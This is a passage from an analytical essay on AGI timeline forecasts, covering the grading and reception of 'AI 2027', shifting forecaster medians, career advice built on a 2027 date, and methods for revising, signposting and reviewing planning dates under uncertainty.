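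Lifland sympathised and agreed that the group would lose "a bunch of credibility" if superhuman coders did not arrive by 2027. He said they plausibly should have lengthened the story, but he disputed that they had presented it as certain, since they had put caveats in many places. Scott Alexander, the co-author who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, subtitled his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

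In a later discussion, another reader asked why the authors hadn't chosen 2029 or 2030, which would still have sounded very soon to the public and kept the story relevant for longer. Someone replied that it can be just as prudent to warn of a serious danger that might come earlier, even if it probably won't. A co-author thought the most likely year was a fair choice as long as it fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it.

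If the title is a date by which readers should be ready, the percentile rule implies that an author who gives that date a 20% chance is treating a warning a year late as four times as bad as one a year early. Kokotajlo gave it nearly 50%, so for him the two errors were almost equally bad. His colleagues gave it lower odds and therefore needed a much stronger argument for the same title.

The critic worried that people might stop listening to later warnings after 2027, and neither figure includes that harm. The foundation's security upgrade will still work when AGI arrives if it is ready two years early, but a warning that readers dismiss in January 2028 may not work in 2029.

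### Grading the first year

*AI 2027* includes many numbers so that it could be checked before 2027. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. These are some of the results.

| | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
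| OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Progress on the measurable predictions was estimated at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's broader descriptions were more accurate. For example, it correctly predicted that AI agents would be able to book things for people but would struggle to attract many users.

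In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best people, during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those numbers by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Accounting for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

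The 65% figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. Averaging within each category of prediction and then across the categories gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The authors trusted these higher figures less because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. On one important measure, how long a programming task AI can complete, the pace was 66% when compared with a graph the authors had published with an error in it, and 104% when compared with the path their model should have shown.

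A low score can also come from a mistake about the starting point. One of the lowest scores, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a comment on the AI blog Second Thoughts, a co-author said the score was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of the speed-up, and less because the speed-up was growing slowly. To take invented numbers, suppose they had thought the speed-up was 1.2 times and would reach 1.5, but it was really 1.05 and reached 1.25. The actual rise would be two-thirds of the predicted rise, but only a sixth if measured from the mistaken starting point of 1.2.

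By the summer of 2026, estimates of the pace ranged from 70% to 90%, depending on the method, with a main estimate of about 75%. If that pace continued, AI would automate programming around the middle of 2027. At 60%, it would do so in early 2028.

The rise from 65% to 75% may partly reflect AI catching up with the story, but the two figures don't measure the same things. The authors had dropped their old predictions about test scores in mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench. They still recorded clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects under the state, as it does in the story by mid-2026, and a survey showed no growth in public attention to AI, which they considered their biggest error.

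The authors were grading themselves, and some of the wording was vague enough to give them a lot of leeway. One reader objected that they reported a lead of up to two months without naming the leader. The prediction that companies would update their models "frequently" could mean every few months or every day. Even so, the exercise was more informative than waiting for 2027, because it showed by early 2026 that the scenario was probably running late but hadn't failed. The authors doubted that anyone could be highly confident, even by the end of 2026, about whether the rapid improvement would begin in 2027.

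### Moving medians and bad headlines

The two men's medians for AGI moved in different ways, and not always later.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, "AI 2027" added a paragraph to its introduction "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that its authors didn't know when AGI would come, that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians had been somewhat later.

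The paragraph didn't prevent the misunderstandings. When the group released a new forecasting model the next month, several newspapers ran stories about the change. The Guardian's headline said a leading expert had delayed the date for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Inc.'s headline said an expert who had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027 was now changing his timeline. Inc. was wrong even about the story, in which the deaths come in 2030 and only in one of the two endings.

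AI Futures Project published a list of corrections. Three of the articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several confused the mode (the most likely year) with the median, and also took the new model's default result for Kokotajlo's view, though the website stated that it used Lifland's estimates. Someone who made both mistakes could compare Kokotajlo's most likely year in April 2025 (2027) with Lifland's median in January 2026 (2035) and conclude that AGI had slipped by eight years, although Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half.

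This is the authors' account, but they also accepted part of the blame. They admitted they hadn't displayed their old medians or new most likely year very prominently, and they changed the website to show Kokotajlo's estimates first. A journalist who wanted to compare like with like would have had to search for the numbers.

The word "delay" was also soon out of date. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median was back to about mid-2029, only a year or so later than his median when he published the scenario. In January 2026, Lifland's median was already earlier than it had been when he drafted the story.

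### Did the date cost them credibility?

Plenty of people have predicted a backlash against the 2027 scenario. Ord expects complaints to start once 2027 comes, because so many people heard of the scenario as a prediction. He fears that the public will dismiss its authors and the wider group of people who worry about AI. A commenter on his essay imagined the public concluding that "those tech-bro idiots" are always wrong.

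*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) begins with its author, a sceptic, looking forward to gloating at Christmas 2027 about having been right. He realised that this wouldn't count unless he had published his own predictions, so he wrote that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. This supports Ord's worry, but the date also had the benefit of prompting a critic to make forecasts that people can check.

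Nobody seems to have surveyed people about whether they trust the authors, or AI risk researchers in general, less than they did in 2025. The hostile headlines show that journalists noticed the revision, but they don't show that readers stopped believing the warning. The only evidence on the scenario's overall reception is the authors' own impression, which is favorable. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was mostly positive and at roughly the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thought the title had made people concentrate on the year more than the authors expected. Some readers were annoyed that 2027 wasn't the authors' median forecast, but he believed that many more had come to accept, rightly in his view, that AGI could come soon.

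Kokotajlo's earlier record suggests that a few wrong dates need not ruin a forecaster's reputation. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, another year-by-year story. Astral Codex Ten praised it as astonishingly accurate and then listed its errors. It predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened earlier, in late 2022. Few people seem to hold these misses against him, but readers may be less forgiving when a named year passes and nothing happens.

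It is too early to tell whether *AI 2027* will damage trust in warnings about AI, as many people expect, because 2027 is still to come. A researcher could prepare now by asking a few thousand people how far they trust such warnings and whether they have heard of the scenario, then asking the same people again in early 2028. A larger fall in trust among those who knew the scenario would be the first evidence of this damage, though it would be hard to separate the effect of the title from the effect of everything else they had read about AI in the meantime.

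The date has had one clear use, even for people who doubted it. Redwood Research used the scenario's dates to set checkpoints for Anthropic's forecast. Lifland had hoped for much more work like this. He and his coauthors offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, but most of the entries disappointed him.

### Career advice for a three-year wait

Some people planned their own lives around 2027. Jurkovic wrote the best-known guide to doing so, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, in late 2024, a few months before *AI 2027* came out. He drew on workshops with about 50 participants, though most of the ideas were his own. He defined AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022, and his median forecast for its arrival was the end of 2027.

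He assumed the date without arguing for it and asked what followed. In his story, people still do most of the work at AI companies in 2025 and 2026, and AI agents do most of it from 2027. By the end of 2028, people can no longer contribute to the technical research. The US government takes tight control of the companies in late 2026. Outsiders who want to influence the companies therefore have about two years, after which their views hardly matter.

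Given that window, he advised readers to try to join one of the few organisations that would have influence, or to become someone those organisations would call for advice. He also advised them to write down what they planned to achieve by the end of 2025, 2026 and 2027. Anyone planning to do one thing as preparation for another should consider trying the second immediately. He recommended giving less weight to slow projects than if AGI were 20 years away, and looking after their health, because they would need to be in good shape when events sped up.

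In February 2026 Jurkovic moved his median to the end of 2029. He said his predictions for 2025 had been slightly too optimistic about AI's abilities, and that AI had changed the world less than he expected. Like *AI 2027*, he had overestimated public attention to AI. In a later review of the guide he no longer endorsed its timelines but thought that "the recommendations stand up". He said many people had mentioned the guide to him, and he thought it had helped them think about their careers.

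That shows people used the guide, but not that they chose better careers. Other posts linked to it within about three months, including *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* and *You should delay engineering-heavy research in light of R&D automation*. So if 2027 was too early, the error could spread well beyond Jurkovic's own plans.

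### Which advice depended on 2027?

Jurkovic is right about much of his list. A person who sleeps properly, has a written plan and has thought about several possible futures loses nothing if AGI arrives in 2035. The rest of his advice varies a lot in how useful it would still be if AGI arrived later.

| Jurkovic's advice | If AGI arrives around 2035 |
|---|---|
| Protect your health and plan year by year | Still good |
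| Apply for the job you want now | Good if it costs only an application |
| Skip the steps that prepare you for it | Often wrong |
| Discount slow projects | Wrong if the discount is as large as for 2027 |
| Avoid unnecessary foreign contacts, to help with security clearance | Costly for anyone who might have built ties with China |

He gives the example of someone who plans to spend a year at an unimportant machine-learning company to gain the credentials for an AGI company. He suggests that they consider applying to the AGI company directly. If it rejects them, they can still take the other job, so they should certainly apply. The decision is harder for someone who could get the AGI job now but would be better at it after a year's preparation.

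Suppose T years remain until AGI and the preparatory year makes each later year of work 25% more valuable. Preparing is better when

1.25 × (T − 1) > T

which is true when T is more than five. Someone reading the guide at the end of 2024 had three years if AGI came at the end of 2027, so they should have skipped the preparation. At Jurkovic's new median, the end of 2029, they had exactly five, and the two choices were equal. If AGI comes in 2035, skipping the year was a mistake.

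A reader unsure of the date should have used the average number of years left, because the benefit in this example is proportional to T. If AGI was equally likely to come after 3 years or after 12, the average was 7.5, and the preparatory year was worth taking. So a reader could share Jurkovic's original view that AGI had an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and still have good reason to ignore this advice. This assumes that work in later years counts as much as work in the first few. People who think early arrival gives more leverage would dispute that.

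The same applies to slow projects. A three-year training programme that started in January 2025 would have graduated its first students in January 2028. Its chance of being in time was slightly less than even on Jurkovic's original forecast and better than even on his revised one. Someone who simply planned on 2027 would have rejected the programme, though Jurkovic never told people to give slow projects no weight. Had it gone ahead, its students would have been a third of the way through by early 2026.

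Whether to delay engineering-heavy research depends on when AI gets good at programming and when AGI arrives. If a project needed a year of programming in January 2025, a researcher who started at once would have finished in January 2026. A researcher who waited until mid-2026 might have finished by the end of that year with half the labour, if AI had doubled programmers' speed by then, which was Kokotajlo's median estimate for AI companies that summer. Waiting would cut the time the results are useful before AGI from two years to one if AGI comes at the end of 2027, and from ten years to nine if it comes at the end of 2035. Waiting therefore loses a smaller share of that time when AGI is late, but it saves labour only if AI gets good at programming early.

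These examples suggest that "the recommendations stand up" is too generous a verdict on the whole list. The advice to move fast depended on the date, and a two-year change in Jurkovic's median was enough to turn the preparatory year from a clear mistake into an even choice. This doesn't mean his readers chose badly. AGI could still arrive by the end of 2027, in which case the people who skipped a year of preparation will have been right to hurry.

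### A later date with a different purpose

When events began to fall behind the timeline in *AI 2027*, one reader suggested rewriting the plot as "AI 2030" and checking it month by month. A co-author replied that they had started on something similar, but that they would ask what was likely to happen if AGI took longer rather than just stretch the old story.

In July 2026 the group published a new scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which calls for an agreement between governments to slow AI down. The year in its title means something different from the one in the first scenario, because here the group describes what it thinks should happen and stresses that this is not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 because the American and Chinese governments act to delay it, and without that delay it would have come in 2030.

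AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets its scenario on specific dates, even though its authors don't know how much time is left and think AI companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. They chose dates because they believe most policy proposals prove unworkable when someone tries to write a detailed story in which they succeed, and such a story needs a timeline. In theirs, the two countries make a deal in 2029, only just in time. The authors present the deal as a recommendation and its later effects as predictions.

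2030 is the date in *AI 2040* that most resembles 2027 in the earlier scenario. It lies between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's spring 2026 median forecasts for AGI, and Lifland had told AXRP that AGI would probably arrive in roughly 2030 in the new story if nobody intervened. A reader who compares only the titles could easily conclude that the group has pushed its forecast back 13 years. The group could have expected this misreading after the previous winter's headlines, and it explained the title at the top of its announcement.

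The date of the deal matters more to anyone who wants to act on the plan. The story depends on American politicians seeing AI as inseparable from competition with China by 2028, and one reader of the announcement doubted that they would. If they take longer, the deal comes too late even if the authors are right about 2030. AGI could also come first. In the distribution that Ord reproduced, Kokotajlo gave it a 28% chance of arriving before the presidential term ends in January 2029, and in those cases a deal signed later that year would not stop the race in time. The authors are unsure how much time remains, so they want governments to start on something like their plan soon rather than wait until 2029.

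## When should a planning date be moved or dropped?

Suppose the foundation head plans on 2028, and on 1 January 2029 there is still no AGI. How far she should move the date depends on what she expected to happen after 2028.

Suppose a forecast gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in an early period, 40% in a middle one and 30% in a late one. If the early period passes without AGI, only 70% of the original probability is left, so the middle period's chance rises to 40/70, or 57%, and the late period's to 30/70, or 43%. The ratio between the two stays the same, because the early period passing without AGI gives no reason to favour either.

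Kokotajlo's distribution works the same way. It gives a 27% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the new median is the date when the original cumulative probability reaches 27% plus half of the remaining 73%, or about 63%, which is January 2033. His median would therefore move from 2030 to early 2033 even if nobody had learned anything else about AI. It was about four years away when Ord reproduced the distribution in March 2026, and would be about four years away again in January 2029.

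Other news also arrives as time passes, and it can affect a forecast more than the wait itself. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo moved his median earlier even though another few months had passed without AGI.

### A date that keeps receding

A forecaster whose date is always a few years away can be right every time, even though she sounds evasive. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each year that begins without it. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is 0.8^t, which falls to one half after about 3.1 years. A forecaster who believes this in January 2027 gives a median arrival date of early 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2030, she gives early 2033.

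Her rate becomes harder to defend with each year that passes without AGI. If a rival gives AGI a 5% chance each year, three years without it favour his rate over hers by a factor of only 1.7. After ten years the factor is 5.6, because he gave a wait that long a probability of 60% and she gave it 11%.

A forecaster's estimate of the remaining wait should therefore grow with each year that passes without the event, unless she is certain of the annual rate. If she starts out thinking that rates of 20% and 5% are equally likely, her median wait is about six years. After five years without the event, it is about eight and a half more years.

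A forecaster's treatment of her old forecast helps show whether she moved the date for good reason or to avoid admitting a mistake. A 20% yearly chance of AGI implies a 67% chance within five years. If AGI doesn't come, the chance that it will arrive by the original deadline falls to 59% after one year, then to 49%, 36% and 20% in the years that follow. An honest forecaster can write these numbers down in advance, and she scores the 67% as a miss when the deadline passes. A forecaster who is avoiding the mistake announces a new date and stops mentioning the old one. Planners can ask forecasters now what they will say in a year if AGI hasn't arrived, and what would make them lower the yearly chance. British ministers never had to answer such questions about the Ten Year Rule, because its ten-year period restarted every day.

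A receding date can also lead to poor choices when the forecast behind it is correct. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 20% each year, and every January the foundation head plans on a date two years away. She will always reject the three-year training programme, even though it has a 51% chance of producing its first graduates before AGI. If the programme is worth twice as much as a quick grant when those graduates arrive in time, it is slightly the better choice every year. She should keep her forecast but plan further ahead.

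A planning date should be dropped instead of moved when the reason for choosing it no longer holds. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1960 forecast in which three researchers fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Moving that date to 2030 would have been pointless, because population growth had been slowing since the late 1960s and no longer followed the curve. If the foundation head records why she chose 2028, she will be able to tell whether the event is delayed or her reason for expecting it then has failed.

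### Finding what the plan depends on

The US Army faced a similar problem at the end of the Cold War. It had planned by extending current trends to the most likely future world, and then the Soviet empire collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method that the research organisation RAND developed for the Army. The method starts from an existing plan and has five steps.

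The planner first lists the plan's important assumptions, meaning claims about the future that would significantly change the plan if they proved false. The foundation's 2028 plan assumes at least that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028, that today's leading companies will build it, and that work finished later will be worth little. Planners often overlook assumptions they all share. In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar suggests showing the list to outsiders and telling them it contains everything the planners could think of. The outsiders often add something that seems obvious to them.

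Next, the planner looks for plausible changes, even unlikely ones, that could make an assumption false within the planning period. The Army had assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and Dewar and colleagues admit that few people would have picked the end of the Soviet threat as the most likely reason for that assumption to fail. To keep 16 experts from extending current trends, RAND asked them to imagine waking after 30 years asleep. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before saying what the Army should be doing. The foundation's staff could try this for 2032. If several of them ask whether a government has stopped the largest training runs, the plan should allow for that possibility.

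In the third step the planner names signposts, observations that would show an assumption becoming weaker or stronger. A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. One assumption usually needs several, and they can come from well outside the plan's own subject. Shell once considered an expensive platform for natural gas in the North Atlantic, a project that depended on the price of gas staying high. Better relations between the Soviet Union and NATO countries could have let cheap Soviet gas into Europe, so Shell needed to watch politics as well as the gas market.

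The last two steps are to choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold or to fail, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. Dewar's example is a man with an unreliable car who has a dinner date. Taking the car to a garage is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is hedging. The foundation could shape its second assumption by paying engineers to fit its test for deceptive models to the leading companies' systems. It could hedge against a late arrival by keeping a syllabus and a list of teachers ready, so that the training programme could start within weeks.

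There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues say that a planning method's value can't be proved in the short term, and they rely on planners having found this one useful. In one of Dewar's own cases, a manufacturer learned in late 2000 that its plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The market fell before the company had finished thinking about a downturn, so it was less surprised but not fully prepared. Still, listing assumptions takes only a few days' work, so the list can be worth making even if it helps only a little.

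### Signposts for a 2028 plan

Here are two signposts for AGI arriving sooner than the plan assumes and two for later.

| Direction | Signpost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner | By July 2027, two AI developers report that AI does over half of their AI research | Companies measure themselves, each in its own way |
| Sooner | By July 2027, AI completes software projects lasting several weeks in an independent test | Few tests are that long |
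| Later | The length of task that AI can complete grows less than threefold in a year | The measure changes as well as the AI |
| Later | The largest AI companies cut spending on computing power two quarters in a row | Investors may panic for other reasons |

The two signposts for "sooner" adapt examples from Sarma and colleagues, who say that either development would require planners to revise the assumptions behind long timelines. They also consider trends in investment and computing power more robust signals than anyone's predicted year, though markets can be irrational. The wording matters a great deal. Anthropic's figure of 26% in August 2026 is for research that AI "leads", which is not the same as research that AI does.

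The signpost about task length relies on METR's measurements, which are described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long skilled people take on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that relates that time to an AI model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the time at which that chance is one half. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, horizons were growing about tenfold a year in early 2026 (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months).

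METR's tests can't currently settle the signpost about long projects. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR also skips some models, and its tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* describes a similar difficulty in measuring longer tasks, in a test of what OpenAI's model can do without writing out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 sets of tasks, and the testers had to invent results for longer tasks to get even a rough estimate.

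The estimate of a model's time horizon can also change when the model hasn't. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a new set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made progress look faster. Then, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a statistical mistake cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. When horizons grow tenfold a year, a 55% revision equals about ten weeks of progress. That hardly matters to a forecast for the 2030s, but it could trigger a signpost set at an exact number. The foundation head should compare only models that METR has measured with the same tasks and method.

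She should also decide in advance how far each signpost would move her forecast. Suppose she shares Kokotajlo's estimate of a 27% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. She thinks there is a 60% chance of seeing the signpost about AI research by July 2027 if AGI will arrive by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance if it won't. Seeing the signpost would raise her forecast to 53%, and not seeing it would lower it to 16%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the two results average 27%. If the average were higher or lower, she would already expect her forecast to move in that direction, and she should change it now.

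A development that someone already expected shouldn't move their forecast date much. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, when companies can no longer so quickly increase the share of computing power they spend on one kind of training. It still treats the recent pace as pointing to AGI in about three years. Someone who accepts this forecast could see the slowdown and reasonably keep the same date, while someone who had expected tenfold growth to continue should move theirs later.

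### When to review the date

With a fixed calendar review, the foundation looks at its date every six months, say, whether or not anything has happened. Nobody has to notice anything for the review to take place, but news may wait months for it. If R is the number of months between reviews, news waits R/2 months on average. Let c be the cost of a review, n the number of times a month that news arrives which should change the plan, and s the loss for each month the plan is out of date. The cost per month is then

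c/R + nsR/2

which is lowest when R = √(2c / ns). If a review costs $6,000, an outdated plan loses $4,000 a month and such news comes once a year, she should review every six months. If the news comes four times as often, she should review every three. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s.

A review triggered by a signpost happens sooner than a scheduled one if the planners named the right signposts and somebody is watching for them. But it can't catch a change that nobody thought of, and a long period without a signpost might mean either that nothing has happened or that nobody has checked. The foundation could combine the two rules by holding a review every six months and an extra one within two weeks of any signpost.

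A rolling horizon is another way to limit the harm from a wrong date. The foundation plans five years ahead but commits itself only to the next six months, after which it uses what it has learned to make a new five-year plan. A mistake about 2030 then matters only if it changes what the foundation does now. The horizon must be longer than the foundation's slowest project, or the training programme will never enter the plan. Some next steps also need a commitment longer than six months. The foundation can't promise students a three-year course six months at a time, although it could offer a six-month course first. Dewar adds that even organisations that plan continuously usually have to freeze the plan long enough for managers to approve it.

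Frequent reviews don't require frequent changes. As before, suppose the training programme is worth 2 if its graduates finish before AGI arrives, and a quick grant costing the same is worth 1. If p is the chance that the graduates finish too late, she should start the programme only when p is below 50%. After a year she has spent a third of the money. The rest could either finish the programme, worth 2(1 − p), or fund two-thirds of a quick grant, worth 2/3, so she should continue as long as p is below 67%. After two years the limit is 83%.

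So a forecast that moves between 45% and 60% can change whether she starts the programme but not whether she finishes it. This stability is useful when forecasts change direction, as Kokotajlo's did. A foundation that stopped the programme after one revision and restarted it after the next would pay for the first year twice and get its graduates later. It would also be a mistake to keep a stale date because changing it would be embarrassing. If p rises above 67% after the first year, the money already spent is no reason to continue.

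### Capabilities instead of dates

A plan can also be tied to a capability instead of a date. Instead of "finish the security upgrade by January 2028", the foundation could write "start the upgrade when an AI can break into a well-protected network without help". AI developers' safety frameworks work roughly this way. Sarma and colleagues describe companies committing to stricter precautions when a model shows a specific dangerous ability, such as helping to design a pathogen. The precautions apply as soon as the model has that ability, which may be well before customers can use the model. If the ability doesn't appear until 2040, the company won't have wasted money or effort by taking the precautions too early.

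A capability trigger works well for a developer, who can hold back a model until the precautions are ready. The foundation has no such control, so if it starts a six-month upgrade when AI can already break in, its files are exposed for six months. It would have to choose a weaker ability as the trigger, one that comes at least six months before the dangerous one. It would still have to forecast the time between the two, but a gap of months may be easier to forecast than the date of AGI.

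Someone also has to measure the ability before the model is released, which requires access that few outsiders have. People may also ignore a trigger when it comes. AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached the top of benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and Sarma and colleagues point out that none of these milestones on its own changed policy dramatically. They conclude that indicators should inform a continuing assessment rather than trigger fixed responses, because it is hard to know in advance which threshold will matter. Their caution is reasonable, but it lets anyone who would be burdened by acting argue that the threshold doesn't count. The foundation could review its plan automatically whenever a trigger is met, and decide then how to respond.

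### Counting in doublings

Li and colleagues go further and give a mathematical reason for tying a plan to the pace of progress. They start from a standard model in which AI does all AI research, so that better software produces better software faster:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε)

A is the quality of the software, c sets the overall speed, and ε is positive if progress speeds up further progress enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. When ε is positive, A reaches infinity on a definite date. Nobody expects this to happen literally; the date marks the point where the model breaks down.

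Real improvements come at irregular times, so Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with random steps. In their main example, each step doubles A. The wait for each step is random, but on average it is 76% as long as the one before. This ratio follows from ε = 0.39, an estimate from an earlier working paper. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average, the waits add up to 19 months on average.

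The time left, measured in current doubling times, has the same distribution however far the process has gone. It averages 4.22 doubling times, with a 90% chance of being between 2.15 and 7.10.

| Current average doubling time | Average time left | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 2 months | 8.4 months | 4.3 to 14.2 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 7.1 months |

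The top of each range is about 3.3 times the bottom, so the forecast never becomes more precise relative to the time left. This is another case where the predicted date is right to recede. It moves a day later with each day that passes without a doubling, then jumps 4.5 months earlier when the doubling comes. The average wait for a doubling is also 4.5 months, so the two movements cancel out on average.

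A planner in this model should therefore compare her lead time with the current doubling time. To have a 95% chance of being ready, she must start a twelve-month response while the doubling time is at least 5.59 months (12 divided by 2.15). The equivalent minimum is 2.8 months for the foundation's six-month upgrade and almost 17 months for the three-year programme. If she starts the twelve-month response when the doubling time is 4.5 months, her chance of being ready is 86%. This is why Li and colleagues say that a plan based on their model should be tied to the current doubling time, not to a calendar date.

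That conclusion depends on assumptions that may not hold:

- Every improvement makes the software better, and its timing is random in a way that doesn't depend on how long people have already waited.
- ε never changes, and the planner knows its value and the current doubling time.
- Shortages of computing power and data never slow research down.

The range also depends heavily on the size of each step. The 90% range for the total wait is 15.5 to 17.9 months if each step improves the software by 1%, but 6.9 to 57 months if each step is a tenfold improvement. Nobody knows the right size, and it doesn't correspond directly to anything people can observe. It's also uncertain whether ε is positive. With one illustrative set of probabilities, Li and colleagues get a 26% chance that progress never runs away. In another version of the model, where improvements help research only after a fixed delay,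 A grows extremely fast but never reaches infinity, however short the delay is. Li and colleagues stress that their figures illustrate the mathematics and don't forecast AI development.

The foundation head also can't look up the doubling time she would need. METR measures the length of tasks, and nobody has shown how that relates to A. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human staff, but as Li and colleagues note, that ratio doesn't measure how much research the agents contribute.

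Their most useful result for her may be about signposts. They imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it happens and wants to tell accelerating progress from steady progress, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If progress comes in doublings, the observer needs to see nine of them, which takes 17 months on average and leaves less than two months. If it comes in steps of 1%, the observer can decide after about seven months, with about ten left. A planner who waits for proof that progress is accelerating could therefore be too late for a six-month upgrade, so she should act on weaker evidence and accept some false alarms.

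### Why budgets, laws and hiring still need dates

Even if the foundation adopted the rule "start the upgrade before the doubling time falls to 2.8 months", it would still need money in its account and an available contractor when that time came. Its board approves a budget for a year. A law takes effect on a stated day so that everyone knows when they must obey it. A teacher considering a job on the training programme wants to know when it starts and how long the salary will last. In each case, people need a date they can agree on without arguing about measurements. If the teacher's contract depended on METR's estimates, a statistical correction could end the job.

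One instruction can combine a date and a capability, such as "finish the upgrade by January 2028, or within six months of either signpost for 'sooner', whichever comes first". The date lets her set the budget and book the contractor, and the signposts let her bring the work forward, provided she keeps some money free to pay for that. If a signpost for "later" appears instead, she can postpone the January 2028 deadline at the next review, as long as the contractor hasn't started.

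Once the upgrade is finished, she should delete the planning date she used for it. Otherwise a colleague may find "AGI 2028" in an old budget and use it to decide when to close the malaria clinics.
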